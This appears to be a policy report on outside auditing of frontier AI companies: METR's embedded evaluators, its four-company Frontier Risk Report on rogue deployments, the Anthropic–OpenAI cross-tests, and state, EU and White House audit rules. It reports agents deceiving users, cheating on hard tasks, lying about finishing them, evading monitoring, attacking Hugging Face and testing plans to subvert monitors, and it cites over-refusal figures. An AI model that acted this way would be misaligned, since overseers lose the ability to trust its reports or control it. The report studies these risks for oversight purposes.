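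Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

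OpenAI says its dismissal of three safety researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (statement printed in full in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but did not say what it was. They also promised to continue working with outside assessors.

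Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details in public. The three had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. That counts against their worry, though they regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

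Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious. Suppose an engineer knows about a failed test that isn't in any report. If she isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator, and has just seen colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders, her safest choice is to say nothing. Clear written rules about what staff may share would help, as would the private staff interviews that METR has asked developers to allow.

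### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so the regulator sends people to work where the information is. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The two arrangements are similar in the access they provide but quite different in most other ways.

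METR is at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement. A US bank, by contrast, cannot refuse its examiners, who have a legal right to see its records and whose agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without common standards, AI companies could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

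Governments can still sue AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and can end in a court order, but it usually begins after the damage is done.

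Banks again have the stronger system for staffing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR has six people at Anthropic and is still working out how to do the job.

METR takes no money from AI companies, whereas some US bank regulators depend on fees from the banks they supervise. But the banks must pay those fees and cannot choose their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. METR has also disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they let it use their models for free and work with unreleased ones. Faculty is less independent, because Anthropic both chose it and pays for its work.

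Rotation is meant to keep examiners from growing too close to a bank. The terms that Reuters and Clubic describe include no rotation rule, and it would be hard to introduce one. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and qualified people often know or have worked with staff at the companies. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Moving evaluators between companies would also increase the risk of leaks.

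David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. People with similar beliefs may well overlook the same things. METR has nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports.

METR can publish reports on the companies it evaluates, while US bank examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. The public may therefore learn more from an evaluator without legal powers than from an examiner who has them, provided the company doesn't redact too much.

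### Can six people audit an AI company?

Krell thinks six evaluators cannot cover everything. Evaluators with an employee's access also receive as much material as an employee, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. He expects six people who also have to design their own tests to spend most of their time keeping up with it. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, and nobody knows whether the other areas have problems too.

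How serious this is depends on how common the problem is. Suppose the six each read 100 randomly chosen transcripts of agents' work a day. Together they read 3,000 in a five-day week. If agents misbehave in one transcript out of every 1,000, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one transcript among a million is dangerous, the chance of finding it is 0.3%. Six people can therefore find a widespread fault quite quickly but will probably miss a rare one, unless they learn where to look from an employee or an automated search.

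The calculation also assumes that the evaluators can draw from all the transcripts and recognise misbehaviour. At OpenAI in August, the researchers did not have a complete set of transcripts for most of their visits.

Two people found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and one METR employee did the same at Anthropic in a three-week exercise that METR reported in March. The case for embedding even a small team is that nobody outside could have found these weaknesses. Neither exercise covered the whole company, but both gave the company something specific to fix. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed Anthropic's terms as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

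Both sides are right about different tasks. Six people are enough to investigate a suspicion, test a safeguard or check a claim in a risk report. They are too few to certify that nothing dangerous is happening anywhere in the company, so a lack of warnings from them does not show that it is safe. Krell says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Faster research will also give them more to read.

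Placing more evaluators at Anthropic would still provide evidence only about Anthropic. If METR's team finds that agents there evade monitoring, it will need evidence from other companies to tell whether the cause is Anthropic's training or something common to all such models.

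## One assessment of four companies: the Frontier Risk Report

In a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. The report covers internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents might take computing power for their own purposes or tamper with the code that trains the next model.

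Risk assessments usually cover a single model around the time of its release. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could also consider what the agents had permission to do and who was monitoring them. The previous autumn, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had set out the plan to assess each developer periodically and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry.

### What the companies provided

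Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. This included their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each company also supplied non-public information on the same subjects:

- what these models could do
- how the company used AI internally
- how it monitored that use
- how fast its AI was progressing

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The public report came last. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

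None of the four companies could veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement, so the report does not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

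A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public would have read the same report and never known. The four companies in the report were all willing to accept publication, so their results may look better than the industry's as a whole.

METR says it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but wants clearer rules next time on what companies must disclose.

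### Means, motive and opportunity

METR divided the risk as a detective might. It asked whether agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed. The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and what the companies had told METR. It also included 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly gone against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

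| Part of the risk | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to verify. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
| Motive | Would they attempt harmful actions? | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
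| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. The most advanced models had to reason in words on hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work. |

Outside testers also found weaknesses in internal monitoring.

A serious rogue deployment needs all three, and in early 2026 the agents mainly lacked the means. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a careers nonprofit that covers AI risk, gives two examples. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing. In the other, Anthropic's best internal models assessed 32 plans for subverting the company's monitoring, half of them effective, and did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

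METR concluded that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It was more confident that they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this limit on what agents could do to rise substantially within months. 80,000 Hours drops the word "plausibly" when it introduces the conclusion, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

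The reassuring part of the conclusion assumes that a company is actively investigating. OpenAI missed the warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had started those agents itself for training and tests, so the episode does not neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but it shows that agents that an investigation would stop can still do damage before one begins.

### What METR reported by company

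METR stated its main conclusion for all four companies together, but some of the evidence is about a named company or model, and much of what 80,000 Hours quotes concerns Anthropic. In one programming task, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR made the task hard enough. The test with the 32 plans came from METR's three-week exercise inside Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had proposed separately from the pilot. METR had no equivalent exercise at the other three companies, so its evidence on their monitoring depended more on what they disclosed.

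Anthropic could therefore look worse than the others only because it let an outsider examine it more closely. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that the company is uniquely vulnerable. The incident list has a similar problem, because METR drew part of it from private reports by the companies. A company that records its agents' misbehaviour carefully has more incidents to report than one that doesn't.

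METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and a combined result can hide large differences. Suppose monitoring catches 95% of rogue attempts at three companies and 55% at the fourth. The average is 85%. If agents make 100 attempts at each company, 60 go undetected, 45 of them at the fourth company. Readers who know only the average, including the companies' customers, cannot tell which company needs to improve.

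The four companies' safeguards differ. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none as far as 80,000 Hours knew. METR's overall conclusion gives a lower and an upper limit for all four companies but doesn't rank them within that range.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) takes the opposite approach and grades companies by name. Anthropic received the highest overall grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which took part in METR's pilot, received failing grades. Named grades put more pressure on a company, but a company is less likely to open its internal systems to an assessor who will publish an unflattering ranking, so METR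 gave up much of the comparison in exchange for access.

### What a shared protocol adds

Readers cannot compare figures from four separate reviews. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. This figure and the 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 don't show that OpenAI's model is more honest, because the tasks were different and models cheat far more when a task is very hard. Testing every company's models on the same tasks would make the comparison fair, at least for those tasks.

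Asking every company the same questions also exposes gaps. If METR asks four companies what share of agent activity they monitor and only three can answer, the fourth's inability to answer is itself a finding. A report that the fourth company wrote about itself might omit the subject. The company may remove or anonymise such findings before publication, but METR still sees them.

Companies also had less room to choose the questions in the pilot. METR started from its own questions and did not need the companies' approval for its overall conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, by contrast, it was judging an argument that Anthropic had constructed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto that review,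 though it removed nothing.

The pilot showed that one outside assessor could use the same procedure at four large American AI companies in the same month and reach a joint conclusion. The companies have different owners and models, so the procedure does not depend on conditions at Anthropic alone. This is evidence that the assessment transfers among companies that agree to it. The pilot did not test it on an unwilling company, and it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the assessment made any of the four companies safer.

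A shared protocol can also cause correlated failures, because a danger that METR's questions leave out is left out at all four companies. Ajeya Cotra, who led the pilot with Hjalmar Wijk, thinks the field is still far from knowing the right questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She would put less effort into verifying companies' current safety claims, which she considers too vague to verify, and more into producing new evidence.

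Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the assessor as well as the company. Publication would also help the companies learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, and she reports that one attempt to do so was very difficult. Anonymised findings are of little use for this, because a company that wants to copy a good monitoring system needs to know how it works.

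Some shared standards cover how evaluations are conducted but let assessors choose the questions. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, and to STREAM, which sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons. Such standards could let assessors use different methods while giving readers the information they need to compare the results.

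### One assessor and no second round

No other team repeated METR's assessment with the same models and documents. Another team might have judged the same incidents less severely or given more weight to the gaps in monitoring. A repeat would be especially useful for checking the use of "plausibly", which depends more on judgement than on any single measurement.

A second team would be hard to find. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that even METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A second team from such a small field might also miss the same problems that METR misses.

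The results cover one month, and models and safeguards have changed since. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and 80,000 Hours expected it to include any company willing to take part. By late November there was no sign of a second assessment of all four companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed only the spring pilot and an exercise from August to October, the same months as METR's study at Anthropic.

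METR has instead proposed a new set of questions to developers. They cover three subjects: internal incidents and whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment; whether agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. The third would extend the Anthropic measurement to other companies if they agreed.

METR's summary of the pilot names no company that declined or withdrew, and the silent exit option would have kept any withdrawal private. xAI has given METR access to models and tokens for other work but was not part of the pilot. The Decoder lists Amazon among the companies that have run risk assessment pilots with METR, but Amazon is not in the report. The Decoder's listing could refer to a separate project, so it is not evidence that Amazon withdrew.

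All four companies kept the power to stop their own systems and to change their own rules. METR chose the questions and did some of the checking, but each company could withdraw whenever it wanted.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival companies can also check one another. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. Each relaxed some of its models' external safety filters so that the other could finish its tests.

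*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and the same tests of its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A version of Claude acted as an auditor, playing simulated users and inventing situations that might provoke bad behaviour. A Claude judge then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

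No model was egregiously misaligned, but all of them behaved in concerning ways in some simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing too readily with users and sometimes encouraging apparent delusions. Overall, o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models.

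OpenAI (2025) tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass its safeguards, factual questions, and situations that might lead it to scheme. Claude did slightly better than o3 at following the system's instructions when a user contradicted them. It was less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It refused to answer the factual questions up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more false statements.

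The two sets of results differ on which model seems too cautious. In Anthropic's simulations, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. On OpenAI's factual questions, Claude seemed to refuse too much. Both results can be correct, since declining harmless work is different from declining to guess a fact. But a company could make either model look better by choosing to publish only one of the tests.

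Rivals know where to look for problems because they build similar systems and already have tests for them. OpenAI found that some of Anthropic's test scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, covered areas it had not prioritised. Many others closely matched OpenAI's own research plans, so the two companies may also share blind spots.

A company can also test a rival's model with prompts designed for a different one. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took prompts that human testers had found to work against particular models and reused them on the others. OpenAI acknowledges that these prompts specifically targeted its own models, which could make Claude look stronger than it is, since the test might have missed some of Claude's weaknesses.

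Each company also has an interest in the result, and could exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers or understate them in the hope of similar treatment. The findings give some reason to trust both companies, since each reported that the other's models did better than its own in some areas. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which would also have given each a chance to object.

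Anthropic and OpenAI saw less when they tested each other's models than METR did in the pilot. They tested models that were already public, and Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Neither company examined how the other monitored its internal agents, which is the information competitors are least likely to share. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the tests did not cover.

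Anthropic revoked the special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, an excerpt from an article in the technology outlet Techzine. Companies that check each other by agreement can therefore lose access over a dispute unrelated to safety.

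## Audit laws and the White House Accord

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other US state does this, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developers will still choose and pay the auditor, and write most of the rules that the auditor applies.

### The Illinois law

The Illinois Senate passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

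SB 315's heaviest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing total. A delivery company that lets a purchased model rewrite its route-planning software does not train a model, so SB 315 does not apply to it, no matter how much the software changes.

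SB 315 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
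- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. But the developer sets the thresholds and decides which safeguards are enough. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor half of all sessions in which agents work on its code. If the auditor confirms that it does, the developer has complied with its framework, even if half is far too little.

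The state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework, which makes the framework's promises more costly to break than those in a voluntary policy. The company can still change the framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Under SB 315, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause in much the same way as it did in February 2026.

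### How the yearly audit works

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.
2. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.
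3. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The report also covers the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General.

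The developer redacts the report itself. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify what it removed. The officials who enforce SB 315 have a right only to the redacted report. If a developer cuts the passage that explains a serious deviation, the officials may not learn enough to know they should investigate.

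Neither the auditor nor the state can halt a model on the grounds that it is dangerous. The closest thing to that power is a filing rule. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement about the developer's owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Fines for more serious breaches, such as skipping the audit, go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so a $3 million fine equals little more than half an hour of its revenue.

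### Internal deployment and automated research

SB 315 directly covers internal deployment. A large developer must send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer's framework must also address models that circumvent oversight inside the company.

Automated AI research is not one of the ten subjects. A speed-up like the one METR measured at Anthropic is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the definition, although it could make one of the listed incidents more likely. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for automated research, so an auditor could check whether Anthropic followed it. If a developer's framework had no such threshold, the auditor would have nothing to check about automated research.

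Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it occurred. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Two of the four categories of incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. This category might apply, because OpenAI's agents were cheating on a cybersecurity test, not a test of deception. But OpenAI would have made that judgement first, and it had an incentive to read the category narrowly.

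SB 315 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside auditors, so an employee who lost their job for warning METR about a hidden risk could not rely on this protection.

### California and New York

Like Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to write and publish their own frameworks and report serious incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires an audit like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

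California has instead begun regulating the auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also work out how to suspend or remove an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

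Under SB 813, a company can pay an auditor at market rates but does not have to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presents it as a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must avoid relationships that would impair their independence. Members of the public can report auditors for misconduct, and the state can remove from the register any auditor who breaks the rules. The Illinois duty to hire an auditor begins a year before the deadline for the register,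 so the first Illinois audits may take place before the register exists.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives a public authority more power than any of the state laws. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

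A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 after consulting companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to both companies.

Under the Code, the developer again writes its own framework and chooses its own evaluators. It must use independent outside evaluators for a model with systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe or safer than one that has already gone through the full process. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. Because few qualified evaluators are available, developers may be able to use the second exception often.

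Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, normally without redactions. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, 400 times the higher fine in Illinois.

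Under the Code, developers should also consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they look for systemic risks. The rules are weaker on internal deployment, because the Act's duties depend largely on whether a model reaches the EU market. A developer that kept its best model in-house and used it only to build the next one could argue that most of the duties did not yet apply.

### The White House Accord

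On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including controls to stop models from hacking other systems
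- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work as intended
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no new legal requirements. It sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices themselves.

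The accord has one advantage over the Illinois audit. Its auditor examines whether a company's controls work "as intended", while an Illinois auditor mainly examines whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. This matters because a company can follow every step of a monitoring procedure and still have a monitor that agents easily evade. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so this may be a low standard.

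State law may make it riskier to lie about promises made under the accord. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, will bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A signatory that falsely claimed to have working controls against bioweapons could be fined in Illinois. A signatory that admitted it had no external auditor would break the accord but face no legal penalty under it.

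| Instrument | Who sets the safety standard | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who receives the audit report | Who outside the company can stop a model | Internal use and automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, on subjects listed by the state | Developer | Developer; state and public get redacted copies | Nobody, on safety grounds | Covers internal use; does not name automated research |
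| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer, on subjects listed by the state | No audit required | No audit required | Nobody, on safety grounds | Similar to Illinois |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No binding standard for models; state sets criteria for auditors | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | Nobody | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU sets general duties; developer writes its framework | Developer | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | European Commission, for the EU market | Limited cover for internal use; Code names automated research |
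| White House Accord | Signatories | Company | Board committee | Nobody | Covers training; does not name automated research |

All of these instruments let the company choose its auditor. In the EU, a public authority can at least run its own evaluation of the model if it doubts the auditor's result.

### Federal bills and the dispute over state law

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress already had several proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. An August opinion article in Fortune (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, from the same two members, among several bipartisan proposals for overseeing frontier AI. A Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before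 deployment, which none of the state laws requires.

Much of the argument is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The White House tried again in March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption.

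The June draft is narrower. ArcaMax reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and that this override would expire after three years. Readers disagree about how it would affect existing laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the California and Illinois laws would survive. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks that the draft as written would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

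The word "development" may explain the disagreement. A duty to manage the risks of models that help build other models looks much more like regulation of development than a duty to publish a report when a model is released, which seems to regulate deployment. The rules most relevant to self-modifying systems could therefore be the first that a court strikes down.

Supporters of preemption say that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of 50 different laws. According to Fortune's article, however, the states are in effect setting a national standard, and the close resemblance between the three frontier laws supports this. Illinois would also accept a single federal standard if it were strong enough, since SB 315 lets a developer comply by instead following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. Illinois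 and California use preemption themselves to stop their cities from making their own rules on frontier AI.

None of these bills had become law by August 3, 2026. On that date, Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI legislation listed only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. The newer federal measures are lighter than these bills. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from late October, describes a voluntary approach that Trump called "self-policing". On October 4, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and as of December 2026 the report is not due for at least another month.

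### Companies that help to write the rules

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed SB 315. Anthropic also published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026, and a bill it had drafted leaked. A company that drafts a law can steer it towards what the company already does and away from what would burden it most. This concern partly applies to SB 315, because Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before any state required them and the law gives nobody the power to stop their models.

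The yearly audit is a new burden, but a company that already takes precautions may support it so that its rivals bear the same burden. A regulated company's support therefore does not prove that a rule is weak. How the rule changed while companies were lobbying is more informative.

The organisation Fathom was the source of California's SB 813 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). In April 2025 the bill offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Legislators later removed this protection, which was valuable to companies, but they also removed a state commission that would have written standards for the audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes two levels, one for compliance with the law and a higher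 one for best practice.

Under the final version, the working groups that will help identify standards must include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Competitors can correct one another's claims about what is technically possible, but they are less likely to disagree about a rule that would be expensive for all of them.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version weakens this rule, barring them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor can hope for an offer as soon as the work is finished. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed the bill, but this does not show that lobbying caused the change.

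A draft executive order in May 2026 gave the federal government 90 days to review frontier models, and the version Trump signed cut this to 30. A consultant cited by PPC Land (2026) says Trump had delayed signing after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, but this is one person's account.

### What agencies know

If companies should not write the rules, someone else must know enough to write them. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Being good at responding to disasters would not qualify such an agency to judge whether a monitoring system would catch a deceptive model.

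Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. If a state had in 2025 required models to pass a safety test based on SWE-bench Verified, it would have had to replace the test a year later, after OpenAI found widespread faults in the benchmark. This is a good reason to let developers propose technical methods, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because that decision concerns other people's safety and requires less knowledge of the code.

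Auditors face the same shortage of knowledge. SB 315 requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the profession it describes "does not exist". According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce similarly called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards, and warned that a register of auditors would "breed distrust". A supporter answered that business relies on audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could create similar confidence. Both may be right, since a register can identify bad auditors only after someone has set standards for their work.

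A state could set the required outcomes and license private auditors to check them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this for AI in 2019 and called it "regulatory markets". Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a state agency and change their methods faster, while elected officials still decide how much risk is acceptable. California has adopted only part of this idea, because it will license auditors without setting binding safety outcomes for them to check.

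### Would private auditors compete by being lenient?

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. SB 315 bars a developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, but this rule covers only the current audit. The developer can hire someone else next year, and SB 315 does not require it to keep an auditor for a fixed term or to explain why it changed auditors.

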